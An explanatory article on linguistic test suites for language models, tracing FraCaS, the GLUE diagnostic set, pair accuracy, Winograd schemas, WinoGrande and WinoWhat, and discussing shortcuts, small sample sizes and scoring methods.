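# Test suites of linguistic phenomena for language models: negation, coreference, ellipsis, presupposition, metonymy and monotonicity

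## What a linguistic test suite checks

A linguistic test suite is a set of short, controlled examples that checks how a language model handles particular features of language, one at a time. A language model is a program that assigns probabilities to words in context, so it can fill a gap in a sentence, continue a text or answer a question. The builders of a suite, mostly computational linguists, choose examples that a competent reader answers easily and group them by phenomenon. One group may test only the effect of the word "not", and another may test whom "she" refers to. A suite is a behavioural test, meaning that it uses only the model's inputs and outputs.

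General benchmarks pool mixed questions and report the share that the model got right. Suppose that 50 of the 1,000 questions in a reading benchmark hinge on a "not". A model that gets only those 50 wrong scores 95%, and a reader couldn't tell from that score that it has a problem with negation. Bohacek, Scherrer and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering Competency Gaps in Large Language Models and Their Benchmarks*, cite a real example from an analysis of the mathematics benchmark MATH, where an overall score of 54% broke down into topic scores between 27% and 74%. Using a tool that splits a model's internal activity into tens of thousands of labelled concepts, they also found that 314 concepts, about 1%, were effectively absent from a set of ten benchmarks, so no average over those ten can reveal a weakness in those concepts.

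A test suite exposes a weakness because it consists almost entirely of sentences that test for it. In *Beyond Accuracy*, Ribeiro, Wu and colleagues (2020) ran sentences such as "I thought the plane would be awful, but it wasn't" through three commercial programs that label text as positive or negative. Each program got at least 90% of them wrong, although models scored about as well as humans on standard benchmarks for the same task.

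Models have improved a lot since then, but their abilities are still uneven. *The LALA Benchmark* (Foster, McGillivray and colleagues, 2026) tested 17 models, including Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, on 236 questions by linguists, philosophers and literary scholars. Human graders gave the models an average of 48.1% on propositional logic (how "and", "or", "if" and "not" combine statements), 31.3% on word meaning, and 25.4% on questions with misleading premises or deliberately altered wording. Small and untuned models lower these averages; Claude Fable 5 scored 72.3% overall. The categories also overlap, and each grade covers the whole answer, so a low score for word meaning may partly reflect difficulty with another part of the question. A test suite is meant to isolate the cause of an error by keeping everything in each example easy except the one thing under test.

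### Six phenomena

AL Jallad, Ghneim and Rebdawi (2025) surveyed test suites in English, Arabic and several other languages and found no standard set of phenomena or common way of naming them. Researchers have repeatedly tested the six phenomena below.

Negation reverses a statement. A reader of "The pharmacy is not open on Sundays" infers that a Sunday trip for aspirin will be wasted. Removing "not" leads to the opposite inference, though the two sentences look almost the same.

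Coreference is the relation between two expressions that refer to the same person or thing. The textbook chapter *Coreference Resolution and Entity Linking* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026) gives the example of a booking system that offers a 2pm flight on United and a 4pm one on Cathay Pacific. When the customer replies "I'll take the second one", a listener infers that the customer wants the 4pm flight. The earlier mention, which gives the later one its meaning, is called the antecedent. Pronouns such as "she" and "it" also need an antecedent.

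In ellipsis, the speaker leaves words out and the hearer restores them. A reader of "Lauren can play the guitar and Mike can, too" understands that Mike can play the guitar, although "play the guitar" is not repeated after "Mike can". The example comes from Merchant's *Ellipsis* (2016), which describes the phenomenon as "meaning without form".

A presupposition is something a speaker takes for granted rather than asserts. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Presupposition* (2011) gives the example "China has stopped stockpiling metals", from which a reader infers that China used to stockpile them. The word "stopped" is the presupposition trigger. The inference still holds when the sentence becomes a question ("Has China stopped stockpiling metals?") or a denial ("China has not stopped stockpiling metals"), which linguists call projection. The original sentence also implies that China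 is not stockpiling metals now, but the question and the denial do not.

In metonymy, a speaker refers to one thing by naming something associated with it. Someone who hears "The kettle is boiling" infers that the water is boiling, not the metal.

Monotonicity concerns whether a sentence stays true when a broader or narrower term replaces the original. If Ana bought a red car, she bought a car. The sentence stays true when the term becomes more general, so the term is in an upward context. If Ana did not buy a car, she did not buy a red car, but if she did not buy a red car, she may still have bought a blue one. Here the term is in a downward context, where only a more specific replacement is guaranteed to keep the sentence true.

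These phenomena interact. Adding "not" turns an upward-monotone context into a downward-monotone one, and linguists use negation to test whether an inference is a presupposition. If an example about ellipsis also contained a negation and an ambiguous pronoun, a wrong answer would have at least three possible explanations, so the sentences in these suites tend to be plain.

### Question formats

Many suites present their examples as natural language inference (NLI). The model receives two sentences, a premise and a hypothesis, and must choose one of three labels. The correct label is entailment if the hypothesis must be true when the premise is true, contradiction if it must be false, and neutral if it could be either. For the premise "The pharmacy is not open on Sundays", the hypothesis "The pharmacy is closed on Sundays" is an entailment, "The pharmacy is open every day" is a contradiction,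 and "The pharmacy sells aspirin" is neutral.

In practice the labels can be looser than that definition. In one example, AL Jallad and colleagues treat "I enjoy research work" as entailing "I like reading research papers", but many people enjoy laboratory work and dislike reading papers. Such a label records what a reader would probably conclude, so a model's answer may differ from it because the answer fits a stricter standard than the annotator used.

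The yes/no question is more natural. The model reads a short text and answers a question about it, as in "The pharmacy is not open on Sundays. Can Ana buy aspirin there on Sunday?" Almost anyone can write and check such items, but a model can get half of a balanced set right by always answering "no".

In a masked word test, the tester hides a word in a sentence and checks which words the model assigns the most probability in the gap. In "The kettle is empty, so it contains ___ water", "no" should rank above "some". The format suits models such as BERT, which Google researchers introduced in 2018, because they are trained to predict hidden words using the words on both sides of the gap. BERT's training procedure picks 15% of the tokens (words or pieces of words) in a text, hides or alters most of them, and adjusts the model according to how much probability it gave to the originals (Jurafsky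 and Martin, 2026, *Masked Language Models*).

A related test, for models that process text from left to right, compares the probabilities of two sentences. The model is given "The kettle is empty, so it contains no water" and the same sentence with "some" in place of "no", and it passes if it assigns the first a higher probability. A single sentence's probability is hard to interpret because long sentences and rare words lower it regardless of meaning. These effects mostly cancel when the two sentences are nearly identical, so *Neural Network Acceptability Judgments* (2018) treats their probabilities as directly comparable.

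Linguists have used this method most for grammar. BLiMP, the best-known collection, contains 67 types of contrast with 1,000 generated pairs for each, according to *Holistic Evaluation of Language Models* (2022). *MultiBLiMP 1.0* (2025) extends the approach to 101 languages. Because a count of correct choices does not show how strongly a model prefers one sentence to the other, the paper also reports the difference between their log probabilities as a measure of the model's certainty.

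### Minimal pairs and pair accuracy

Each item in BLiMP is a minimal pair, two sentences that differ in one small respect, only one of which is acceptable. In suites that test inference, a minimal pair is instead two complete examples that differ only in the feature under test, each with its own right answer.

Test suites use minimal pairs because models can find shortcuts, surface cues that give right answers without the ability the test is meant to measure. *Evaluating Models' Local Decision Boundaries via Contrast Sets* (Gardner, Basmova and colleagues, 2020) cites a finding about SNLI, a large NLI dataset written by paid online workers. The words "sleeping", "tv" and "cat" almost never occur in its entailment examples. A model can therefore learn to rule out entailment whenever "cat" appears, which raises its score because the test portion of the dataset has the same quirk. In a minimal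 pair, both examples contain "cat" but have different answers, so a model can't get both right by relying on that word alone.

A test suite for negation might contain 100 pairs of items that differ only in "not" and have opposite answers. In one pair, the texts are "The pharmacy is open on Sundays" and "The pharmacy is not open on Sundays", and the question is whether Ana can buy aspirin there on Sunday. A model that ignores "not" gives the same answer to both items, so it gets exactly one right in each pair. It scores 50% by item (100 out of 200), but its pair accuracy, the share of pairs in which it gets both items right, is 0%.

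A model that guesses at random would also score about 50% by item, but it would get both members right in about a quarter of the pairs. A third model might get both members right in 50 pairs and both wrong in the other 50, scoring 50% on each measure. The item score alone is not enough to distinguish these three models.

Johnson and Marasović (2023), in *How Much Consistency Is Your Accuracy Worth?*, worked out how far the two measures can diverge. With *n* pairs and *a* items right, the number *c* of pairs that are wholly right must satisfy

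max(0, *a* − *n*) ≤ *c* ≤ ⌊*a*/2⌋

where the brackets on the right mean rounding down. The upper limit holds because every complete pair uses up two right answers. For the lower limit, count the errors: there are 2*n* − *a* of them, and each can spoil at most one pair. A model with 150 of 200 items right thus has a pair accuracy somewhere between 50% and 75%.

Within that range, it is useful to compare a model's pair accuracy with what it would be if the model's errors fell at random. Johnson and Marasović did this with published results for two systems. A parser, a program that works out the grammatical structure of sentences, got 17.3% of its pairs right, and a reading comprehension model got 17.6%. The parser got 55.3% of single items right, so with random errors it would have got about 31% of pairs right. The reading model got 40.1% of single items right, which would have given about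 16%. The parser therefore fell far short of the random-error figure, and the reading model slightly exceeded it. The calculation assumes that all items are equally hard, which is rarely true.

Pair accuracy is also important outside linguistics. *Used, Mentioned, or Condemned?* (2026) adopts it for detecting misogyny in mixed Hindi and English, where a slur may be abuse in one sentence and part of a complaint about abuse in another. A moderation system that relies only on the slur gets one sentence in each pair right, and its item accuracy can be as high as that of a system that uses context.

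Some test builders write more than two versions of an example. Gardner and colleagues had experts make small edits to items from ten existing datasets, usually so that the right answer changed. They gave a model full credit only if it got every version right, but even without that rule, performance was as much as 25% lower on the edited items than on the original test sets. They caution that such a set can reveal a model's failures but can't prove that it has mastered a phenomenon, because nobody can write every possible variant of a sentence. Researchers disagree about what a failure proves.

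### Fine-tuned and prompted models

The kind of model being tested changed over the period, and the tests changed with it. Around 2019, most tested models were fine-tuned. Developers took a pretrained network such as BERT, added a small classifier on top, and trained the result on labelled examples of one task, often several hundred thousand NLI pairs. A system trained on NLI could only choose among three labels, so anyone who wanted to test it on ellipsis had to recast ellipsis as premises and hypotheses. A wrong answer could come from a weakness in either the network or the fine-tuning examples, which might have contained hardly any ellipsis.

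When testers prompt a general model, they give it the task in words and leave its parameters unchanged. Jurafsky and Martin (2025) note in *Post-training* that plain pretrained models already worked this way for many applications, but that next-word prediction alone can produce only so much. Developers therefore added further training, called post-training, which includes instruction tuning on examples of instructions and good responses. Testers could then ask about ellipsis directly and request an explanation, but a model may now fail because of the wording of the question rather than the sentence it is about.

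The effect of instruction tuning depends on the test format. On the open questions of Foster and colleagues, the pretrained version of Ministral 3 14B, a model from the French company Mistral, scored 2.5%, and the instruction-tuned version scored 34.9%. Some of that gap may come from differences in the prompts and in the permitted length of answers. But instruction tuning can lower results on grammatical minimal pairs scored by probability, as *MultiBLiMP 1.0* found. Hu and Levy reported in 2023 that models could recognise grammatical distinctions more reliably than they could answer explicit questions about them. A pretrained model that fails a prompted test may therefore still pass the same test when it is scored by probability, and a fine-tuned classifier's score from 2019 is not directly comparable with a chatbot's score on the same sentences today.

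## Hand-written suites: from FraCaS to the GLUE diagnostic set, 1996 to 2018

### Sentence collections for parsers

In the 1980s and early 1990s, programs that analysed English usually relied on grammars that linguists had written by hand. A new rule could make a program fail on sentences it had previously analysed correctly, so grammar engineers kept lists of test sentences and ran them again after each change. One popular list, from Hewlett-Packard, had 3,000 English items, but most lists suited only the program they were built for. *TSNLP* ("Test Suites for Natural Language Processing"), by Lehmann, Oepen and colleagues, describes a reusable collection for English, French and German, which the European Commission funded from 1993 to 1996.

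Lehmann and colleagues invented their sentences instead of taking them from newspapers or manuals, because a real sentence often combines several difficulties, which makes an error hard to trace. Published text also contains few of the ungrammatical sentences that a grammar checker has to catch. They made ungrammatical items from grammatical ones by replacing, adding, deleting or reordering words, so "He saw the boy" became "He the boy saw". They used a small vocabulary, mostly avoided ambiguous words and kept the sentences short, so that each item differed from the others in a single respect. The suite had about 5,000 items per language. In English, 3,036 of the 4,618 items were ungrammatical.

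The French aerospace company Aerospatiale, a partner in the project, ran a commercial French grammar checker on the collection. The checker handled agreement well (a singular subject needs a singular verb) but not complementation (the phrases that a verb or adjective requires). It also accepted many ungrammatical items. In Germany, the builders of a parser connected it to the collection to measure the effect of each day's changes overnight. The collection was less useful for testing a checker of simplified technical English, whose rules were mostly about individual words, so the testers had to write many items of their own.

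### FraCaS

A parser can accept "John spoke to Mary, and so did Bill" without recording that Bill spoke to Mary, so a test of meaning has to include a question about what follows from the sentence. The FraCaS project ("A Framework for Computational Semantics") brought together research groups in Amsterdam, Edinburgh, Saarbrücken, Stuttgart and Cambridge. *Using the Framework* (Cooper, Crouch and colleagues, 1996) presented the project's test suite. Stanford University became involved about a decade later, when Bill MacCartney turned the suite into a machine-readable file, though AL Jallad and colleagues credit the suite itself to Stanford.

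MacCartney counts 346 problems in *The FraCaS Textual Inference Problem Set*. More than half have one premise, and the rest have two to five. All but four problems have a question. The usual answers are "yes" (180 problems), "don't know" (94) and "no" (31), which correspond to the NLI labels entailment, neutral and contradiction.

The problems fall under nine topics: quantifiers such as "every" and "no" (80 problems), temporal reference (75), ellipsis (55), plurals (33), comparatives (31), anaphora (pronouns and other expressions that need an antecedent; 28), adjectives (23), attitudes such as believing and seeing (13), and verbs (8). Of the quantifier problems, 64 concern monotonicity. Negation, presupposition and metonymy have no topic of their own, though negation appears in several.

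One of the monotonicity problems has the premise "No delegate finished the report on time" and the question "Did no delegate finish the report?" The answer is "don't know", because a delegate may have finished it late. A companion problem has the premise "Some delegates finished the survey on time", which does imply that some delegates finished the survey. Whether a program may drop "on time" depends on the first word of the premise.

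One ellipsis problem has three premises: "John spoke to Mary", "So did Bill" and "John spoke to Mary at four o'clock". The question is whether Bill spoke to Mary at four o'clock, and the answer is "don't know", because "So did Bill" stands for "Bill spoke to Mary" and includes no time. In the next problem the time comes first ("John spoke to Mary at four o'clock. So did Bill"), so the omitted words include it and the answer is "yes". A program that only looked for "Bill", "Mary" and "four o'clock" in the premises would give both problems the same answer.

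Inference questions can't test everything that TSNLP tested. For example, "John was in Paris yesterday. So did Bill" is ungrammatical, so nothing follows from it that a question could ask about.

In 41 problems the answer is more complicated than "yes", "no" or "don't know". "Smith represents his company and so does Jones" can mean that Jones represents his own company or Smith's, so the answer to a question about either reading is "Yes, on one reading". Some ambiguous problems occur twice. In one pair, John and his colleagues went to a meeting and "They hated it", and the question is whether John hated it. In MacCartney's file the answer is "yes" the first time and "don't know" the second, because "they" may or may not include John. A program that always gives the same answer to the same question must therefore get one wrong.

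For about ten years, hardly anyone ran a program on FraCaS. The project included no evaluations and had no follow-up, as AL Jallad and colleagues point out. The suite was published as a chapter in a report, and its free-form answers could not be scored automatically. But the main obstacle was probably the limitations of the programs at the time. Programs that could handle ordinary text relied on rough matching between sentences, which goes wrong on examples like the one about the delegates. Programs that translated sentences into formal logic were more precise but often failed on ordinary text.

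In 2007 MacCartney and his Stanford colleague Christopher Manning reported the first results on the suite. Their program used natural logic, a method of reasoning directly with the words of a sentence instead of translating them into formulas. The program compared statements, so MacCartney rewrote each question as a declarative hypothesis. He also reduced the complicated answers to standard labels, using his own judgment where necessary. Other researchers have since produced French, Japanese and multilingual versions of the suite.

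### Single phenomena in ordinary text

Meanwhile, most work on inference used real text. From 2005 to 2011, teams competed in the Recognizing Textual Entailment (RTE) challenges, where their programs had to decide whether a hypothesis followed from a short passage, usually from the news. Each phenomenon appeared in few pairs of passage and hypothesis, usually mixed with others, so improving a program's handling of one phenomenon barely changed its score.

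In 2010 Bentivogli, Cabrio and colleagues, in *Building Textual Entailment Specialized Data Sets*, proposed breaking each pair into steps and making a separate example of every step. One of their passages mentions "Doris Lessing, recipient of the 2007 Nobel Prize in Literature", and the hypothesis is that she won the prize in 2007. They made four examples from it:

- The hypothesis repeats the passage but moves the year, so that "the 2007 Nobel Prize in Literature" becomes "the Nobel Prize in Literature in 2007".
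- It turns the description after Lessing's name into a statement that she is the recipient.
- It replaces "is the recipient of" with "received".
- It replaces "received" with "won".

If a program fails only on the last example, its problem is with the words "received" and "won", not with the structure of the sentence.

Bentivogli and colleagues made 206 such examples from 90 RTE pairs. Coreference accounted for 24, ellipsis for five, metonymy for three and negation for one, while 40 required general background knowledge. The sample is small, but it may explain why test builders invent sentences. At this rate, they would have to take apart 3,000 pairs to get 100 natural examples of metonymy.

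The answers were also unbalanced. The correct answer was "entailment" for 23 of the 24 coreference examples and all three metonymy examples, so a program that always gave that answer would score almost perfectly on both. Bentivogli and colleagues tried to write counterexamples, for instance by changing "won" to "refused", but the two annotators found the work slow and often disagreed.

### The GLUE diagnostic set

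*GLUE* (Wang, Singh and colleagues, 2018) introduced the General Language Understanding Evaluation, a benchmark of nine existing tasks with a public leaderboard. It also included a diagnostic set of about 1,100 NLI examples, made by editing real text, to help researchers see what their models were getting wrong.

The GLUE team began with a list of phenomena based roughly on FraCaS. For each one, they looked for a suitable sentence in news, Reddit posts, Wikipedia or academic papers, and edited it in two ways to produce a pair of very similar sentences. They then labelled each pair twice, with each sentence in turn as the premise. One pair is "I have never seen a hummingbird not flying" and "I have never seen a hummingbird". The first sentence neither entails nor contradicts the second, since the speaker may or may not have seen hummingbirds in flight, but the second entails the first.

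Each example has one or more tags for the phenomena in it, such as "quantifiers" and "double negation" for the hummingbird pair. The tags belong to four broad categories: lexical semantics, or word meaning (368 examples), predicate-argument structure, or how the parts of a sentence fit together (424), logic (364), and knowledge (284). The counts add up to more than 1,100 because an example can belong to several categories.

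The correct label is "entailment" for 42% of the examples, "neutral" for 35% and "contradiction" for 23%. A model could therefore reach 42% accuracy by answering "entailment" every time. To avoid rewarding this, Wang and colleagues used *R*₃, a correlation coefficient for three labels. If a model gets *c* of *s* examples right, chooses label *k* on *pₖ* of them, and label *k* is correct for *tₖ* of them, then

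*R*₃ = (*sc* − Σ*pₖtₖ*) / √((*s*² − Σ*pₖ*²)(*s*² − Σ*tₖ*²))

The sum Σ*pₖtₖ*, divided by *s*, is the number of examples the model would get right on average if its labels were shuffled at random. The numerator is zero for a model that gets only that many right. This includes a model that labels every example "entailment", but its denominator is also zero, so its score is set to 0 by convention. A perfect model scores 1. Six language-processing researchers who labelled 100 of the examples averaged 0.80.

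The best of the first models, which came shortly before BERT, scored 0.28. Most were recurrent networks, which process a sentence word by word. Some had additions such as attention, which compares every word in one sentence with every word in the other, or ELMo, word representations that vary with context. The table gives results for three of the 17 models, with *R*₃ multiplied by 100.

| Model | All examples | Double negation | Coreference | Downward contexts |
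|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average of word representations, ignoring order | 9 | 13 | 28 | −11 |
| Recurrent network | 21 | 4 | 21 | 12 |
| Recurrent network with attention and ELMo | 28 | 42 | 33 | −3 |

The model with the best overall score did worse than the plain recurrent network in downward contexts. Wang and colleagues found that models with attention systematically treated a deleted word, or a more general word in place of a specific one, as a sign of entailment, even in downward contexts, where the inference runs the other way. Such a model would tend to wrongly infer "I have no pets" from "I have no pet squirrels".

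Scores for different phenomena are harder to compare, because one group of examples may be more difficult than another. Wang and colleagues advise comparing different models on the same category rather than comparing one model's scores across categories. By that rule, the table doesn't show that the best model understood double negation better than coreference.

### Different names and divisions

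The three inference suites divide up the six phenomena differently.

| Phenomenon | FraCaS | Bentivogli and colleagues | GLUE diagnostic set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negation | No topic of its own | Syntactic | Logic |
| Coreference | Anaphora | Discourse | Predicate-argument structure |
| Ellipsis | Ellipsis | Discourse and reasoning | Predicate-argument structure |
| Presupposition | No heading | No heading | Lexical semantics, as part of "factivity" |
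| Metonymy | No heading | Reasoning | No heading |
| Monotonicity | Quantifiers | No heading | Logic |

Later suites organized their categories differently. AL Jallad and colleagues describe a Chinese set, CLUE, that has nine categories with no subdivisions, so double negation and common sense are at the same level. The Arabic set ALUE is close to GLUE but separates quantification from logic.

Categories with the same name can also differ in content. Under ellipsis, FraCaS includes "John owns a car. Bill owns one too", where "one" replaces the missing noun. The GLUE category also covers information that a sentence leaves implicit. In one example, members of Russia's ruling system "can imagine no other leader", and the reader has to supply "than Putin". Good results on one of these sets would be weak evidence of good results on the other.

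Experts working from a fixed list of phenomena don't always find the same ones in a sentence. The two annotators who worked with Bentivogli and colleagues identified exactly the same phenomena in only 58 of the 90 pairs.

AL Jallad and colleagues found no existing standard and want linguists to supervise a common hierarchy of phenomena, comparable to an ISO standard in industry. Researchers would have to agree on definitions as well as names, since both vary. For example, AL Jallad and colleagues call upward monotonicity "inductive reasoning" and give the example that "I have a cat" entails "I have a pet". But induction usually means reasoning to a conclusion that is only probable, and the conclusion here is certain.

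### Small size

The main weakness of these suites is their small size. FraCaS has eight problems about verbs, so a single answer changes a program's score on that topic by 12.5 percentage points. A program that answers 40 of the 55 ellipsis problems correctly scores 73%, with a 95% margin of error of about 12 points either way. Even that margin is calculated as if the problems were a random sample of ellipsis, but experts picked them.

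The GLUE results may have the same problem. In downward contexts, 13 of the 17 models scored exactly 12, 8 or −3, which suggests that the category is small and that a few answers account for the differences between these scores. The error that Wang and colleagues found in the models' predictions is therefore better evidence than the gap between 12 and −3. They offered the set as a tool for analysing errors and did not expect its scores to reflect performance in applications.

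A small suite is easier to check for mistakes because one person can read all of it. The repeated FraCaS problems with conflicting answers are easy to spot, as is an error in the GLUE guide to monotonicity, which reverses an entailment by stating that "pet" entails "pet squirrel". Similar mistakes would be much harder to find among SNLI's 550,000 crowd-written examples.

Carefully edited examples are also hard to answer correctly through shortcuts. Wang and colleagues trained two simple classifiers on only the hypotheses from large NLI datasets, so the classifiers could learn nothing but shortcuts. On the diagnostic set they got 32.7% and 36.4% right, close to the 33% expected from guessing among three labels. Careful editing offers less protection with models trained on web text, because FraCaS and its answers have been online for years and may be in their training data.

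Experts can check a small suite quickly, but producing a large one takes them a long time. Bentivogli and colleagues processed about four RTE pairs an hour and estimated that all 1,200 would take a trained linguist two and a half months.

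## Coreference: Winograd schemas and their successors, 2012 onwards

To understand a pronoun, a reader has to choose among its possible antecedents, and grammar often determines the choice. In "Maria phoned Tom before she left", gender identifies "she" as Maria, and in "The twins phoned Tom before they left", number identifies "they" as the twins. Syntax rules out Maria as the antecedent in "Maria phoned her", because an English speaker would then say "herself". Word order matters too, as Kocijan, Davis and colleagues (2022) show in *The Defeat of the Winograd Schema Challenge*. If a text mentions that Barbara has two sons and then that Ann has no children, "Her children are in elementary school" seems to be about Ann, although it only makes sense if it is about Barbara.

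When grammar allows a pronoun more than one referent, readers use what they know about the world to choose between them. The computer scientist Terry Winograd gave the standard example in his 1972 doctoral thesis: "The city councilmen refused the demonstrators a permit because they feared violence." Both groups are plural and human, so "they" could refer to either. Readers choose the councilmen, because fear of violence is a reason to refuse a permit. If only "feared" is changed, to "advocated", readers choose the demonstrators, because a council might refuse a permit to people who call for violence.

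### The Winograd Schema Challenge

In 2011 Hector Levesque, a computer scientist at the University of Toronto, proposed using such pairs to test artificial intelligence. He published a longer version with Ernest Davis and Leora Morgenstern in 2012. They wanted an alternative to the Turing test, in which a program tries to pass for a human in conversation. Chatbots can do well on that test by keeping the conversation shallow. In 2014 one convinced 10 of 30 judges that it was human, according to Morgenstern, Davis and Ortiz in *Planning, Executing, and Evaluating the Winograd Schema Challenge*.

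A Winograd schema is a minimal pair in which changing one or two words changes the antecedent of a pronoun. The program under test receives one sentence from each pair, chosen at random, and picks between two candidate antecedents. In the best-known schema, a trophy doesn't fit in a suitcase because "it" is too large or too small. "It" refers to the trophy in the first version and the suitcase in the second.

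As with other minimal pairs, a program that ignores the changed word, for instance by always picking the candidate nearest to the pronoun, scores 50% on average. Levesque and his colleagues therefore thought that scoring well above 50% would require knowledge of the world.

But a program can still exploit the changed word. "The women stopped taking the pills because they were pregnant" is too easy, because pills can't be pregnant. Levesque also excluded "The racecar zoomed by the school bus because it was going so fast", since "racecar" and "fast" often appear together. He wanted the schemas to be "Google-proof", meaning impossible to solve by counting which words occur together on the web.

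Winograd schemas are hard to write. Davis, who wrote most of the published collection, managed about three an hour, and the version researchers usually test on has only 273 sentences. A 2018 analysis by Trichelair and colleagues identified 37 of these (13.6%) that a system could solve using simple word associations, which the schemas are supposed to prevent. In one, a tree crashes through the roof of a house and the speaker has to get "it" repaired. Word associations favor the roof because people often write about repairing roofs and rarely about repairing trees.

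### Scores from 2016 to 2020

The only competition took place in July 2016, with a prize of $25,000. Because Winograd schemas were scarce, the first round used 60 ordinary pronoun problems, mostly from published texts. In one, a donkey wished that a wart on its leg would disappear, "and it did". A program had to score at least 90% to reach a second round with real schemas.

*The First Winograd Schema Challenge at IJCAI-16* (Davis, Morgenstern and Ortiz) reports that four teams entered six programs, which scored between 32% and 48%. Unexpected punctuation in the input files had affected one team's programs, and correcting it raised the best score to 58%. In *Human tests of materials for the Winograd Schema Challenge 2016* (Davis, Morgenstern and Ortiz, 2016), 21 people gave the intended answer 91% of the time, and the organisers then kept the problems on which people agreed most reliably.

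Language models changed the results within three years. The table shows scores on the 273 sentences. People scored 92.1% in one study of the schemas and 96.5% in another.

| Year | System | Score |
|---|---|---|
| 2018 | Rules applied to web search results | 57.1% |
| 2018 | Recurrent language models | 63.7% |
| 2019 | GPT-2 | 70.7% |
| 2019 | BERT, fine-tuned on pronoun problems | 72.5% |
| 2019 | RoBERTa, fine-tuned on WinoGrande | 90.1% |
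| 2020 | GPT-3, without fine-tuning | 88.3% |

Trinh and Le, who built the recurrent system, replaced the pronoun with each candidate in turn and checked which version the model assigned a higher probability. For example, they compared "because the trophy is too large" with "because the suitcase is too large". This method needed no database of facts about containers.

The question format greatly affected scores. The GLUE benchmark presented schemas as NLI, with the councilmen sentence as a premise and "The demonstrators feared violence" as a hypothesis. In 2018, systems based on BERT did no better on this task than always giving the most frequent answer. Researchers then turned the examples back into a choice between candidates, and by June 2019 the best score was 89%.

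### WinoGrande

RoBERTa, Facebook's improved version of BERT, scored 90.1% because it was trained on a much larger collection of similar problems. In *WinoGrande*, Sakaguchi, Le Bras and colleagues (2019) suspected that models were exploiting patterns that the schema writers had introduced by accident. They paid online workers to write new pairs, each built around a word from a randomly assigned how-to article to vary the topics. The workers wrote 77,000 questions. Three other workers checked each question, and 53,000 passed.

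WinoGrande has a blank where the original schemas have a pronoun. In one question, Robert woke up at nine and Samuel at six, and the model must decide which of them "had less time to get ready for school". Changing "less" to "more" reverses the answer.

Sakaguchi and colleagues then removed questions with an algorithm called AFLite, a form of adversarial filtering, which discards the examples that a model finds easy:

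1. They fine-tuned RoBERTa on 6,000 of the questions, which they then threw away.
2. They used this model to convert each of the remaining 47,000 questions into a vector, a long list of numbers.
3. They trained 64 simple classifiers, each on a different random sample of 10,000 vectors, to predict whether the first or second option was correct. Each classifier then predicted the answers to the questions outside its sample.
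4. For each question, they calculated the share of these predictions that were right.
5. They removed the 500 questions with the highest shares, counting only those with a share of at least 75%.
6. They repeated steps 3 to 5 until a round removed fewer than 500 questions or no more than 10,000 remained.

This left 12,282 questions. One of the removed pairs described a monkey that loved to play with balls but ignored blocks because "he found them exciting" or "dull". A model can solve both questions by matching "exciting" with the balls the monkey loved and "dull" with the blocks it ignored. No single word reveals the answer, so a filter based on word counts would probably miss the pattern.

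On the filtered test questions, RoBERTa scored 79.1% and people scored 94.0%. When RoBERTa was given only the words near the blank, it scored 50%, so local word associations weren't enough. But the gap between RoBERTa and people doesn't measure a lack of common sense. The classifiers that filtered out easy questions used vectors from a model already trained on the task, so they may have removed some questions that RoBERTa had answered correctly for good reasons.

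The training results are also hard to interpret. RoBERTa scored 74.7% after training on 10,234 questions from the full collection, but only about 50% after training on the 9,248 filtered ones. The small difference in size can't explain the gap. RoBERTa may have learned something general from the easier questions, or those questions may have helped it learn patterns that the filter had failed to remove from the test.

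Filtering also broke up many of the pairs. Sakaguchi and colleagues reported that about a third of the filtered questions had no partner, but Kocijan and colleagues counted 56%. A question without its partner loses the protection against shortcuts that the schema was designed to provide. Kocijan and colleagues also found questions that contain their own answer, such as one in which a waiter can't cover round tables with square tablecloths because the ___ were square. By 2021 the best fine-tuned model scored about 91% on WinoGrande.

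### Whether pronoun tests measure common sense

*The Defeat of the Winograd Schema Challenge*, by Davis, Morgenstern and colleagues, concludes that models have largely overcome the challenge as a test of pronouns, but that it was never an adequate test of common sense. Davis and Morgenstern had helped to create the challenge. In 2011, the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter had warned Davis that engineers would find "ultra-clever brute-force techniques" that solved the schemas without any understanding.

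Their main argument concerns the designers' assumption that a program would have to use common sense to resolve these pronouns, since people seem to. A language model may instead have learned patterns in text that happen to give the right answer. Even if it has learned that large things don't fit into small containers, it may be able to use that fact only to choose antecedents, whereas a person can also use it to pack a suitcase or follow a film.

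The schemas also cover only a small part of common sense, and only some of what is needed to resolve pronouns. Both candidate referents always appear in the text, which excludes sentences such as "I went to the hospital but they sent me home", which doesn't name the people "they" refers to. Only one schema in the collection requires reasoning about what one person knows about another's beliefs.

Asking a model to explain its choice of antecedent might distinguish knowledge from pattern matching. Researchers had proposed this by 2013, but the test's designers left it out because they had no clear way to grade explanations. Later datasets paired the schemas with correct and incorrect explanations, and models that chose the right antecedent often failed to pick the right explanation.

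Sakaguchi and colleagues, however, found some evidence that training on pronoun problems can help a model with other tasks. They tested RoBERTa on COPA, a set of questions about cause and effect that don't involve choosing an antecedent. It scored 86.4% after training on COPA alone and 90.6% when it had trained on WinoGrande first. They warn that the datasets' biases may have inflated the results.

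Kocijan and colleagues wrote about models from 2022 and earlier, so their examples of AI failing at common sense are weak evidence about today's models. Their argument about the test doesn't depend on those examples, because a model's score on the schemas wouldn't establish that it has common sense, even if it does.

### WinoWhat

A model that understands a WinoGrande question should also be able to answer a paraphrase of it. In *WinoWhat*, Gevers, De Marez and colleagues (2025) reworded the questions in WinoGrande's validation set, whose answers are public, so that the blank came last. The trophy sentence, for example, might become "The trophy doesn't fit in the suitcase, and the item that is too large is the ___". The researchers generated paraphrases with five language models, chose among them, corrected 433 by hand and dropped 82 questions that were already faulty.

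All ten models in the main experiment scored 6 to 12 percentage points lower on the paraphrases. Meta's Llama 2 70B fell from 78% to 70%, and the smallest Llama 2 model fell from 69% to 58%. Scores fell on questions about physical, social, numerical, spatial and temporal knowledge, although a few scores for OPT, an older family of Meta models, rose slightly.

The wording wasn't the only thing that changed, however. For the original questions, Gevers and colleagues inserted each option and compared

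log *P*(words after the blank | words before the blank, option)

With the blank at the end, no words follow it, so they compared

log *P*(option | words before the blank)

The first method scores the same words for both options, so their length and rarity cancel out. In the second, a model may score one option higher only because it is a more common word. Gevers and colleagues think the second method measures coreference better, because the first can reward a natural-sounding continuation. The experiment can't show how much of the drop came from the paraphrasing and how much from the scoring.

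The result for Google's Gemma 2 27B looks unreliable for another reason. The model scored 66% on the original questions, below the 74% of the smaller 9B version and far below the 83.7% that its developers had reported.

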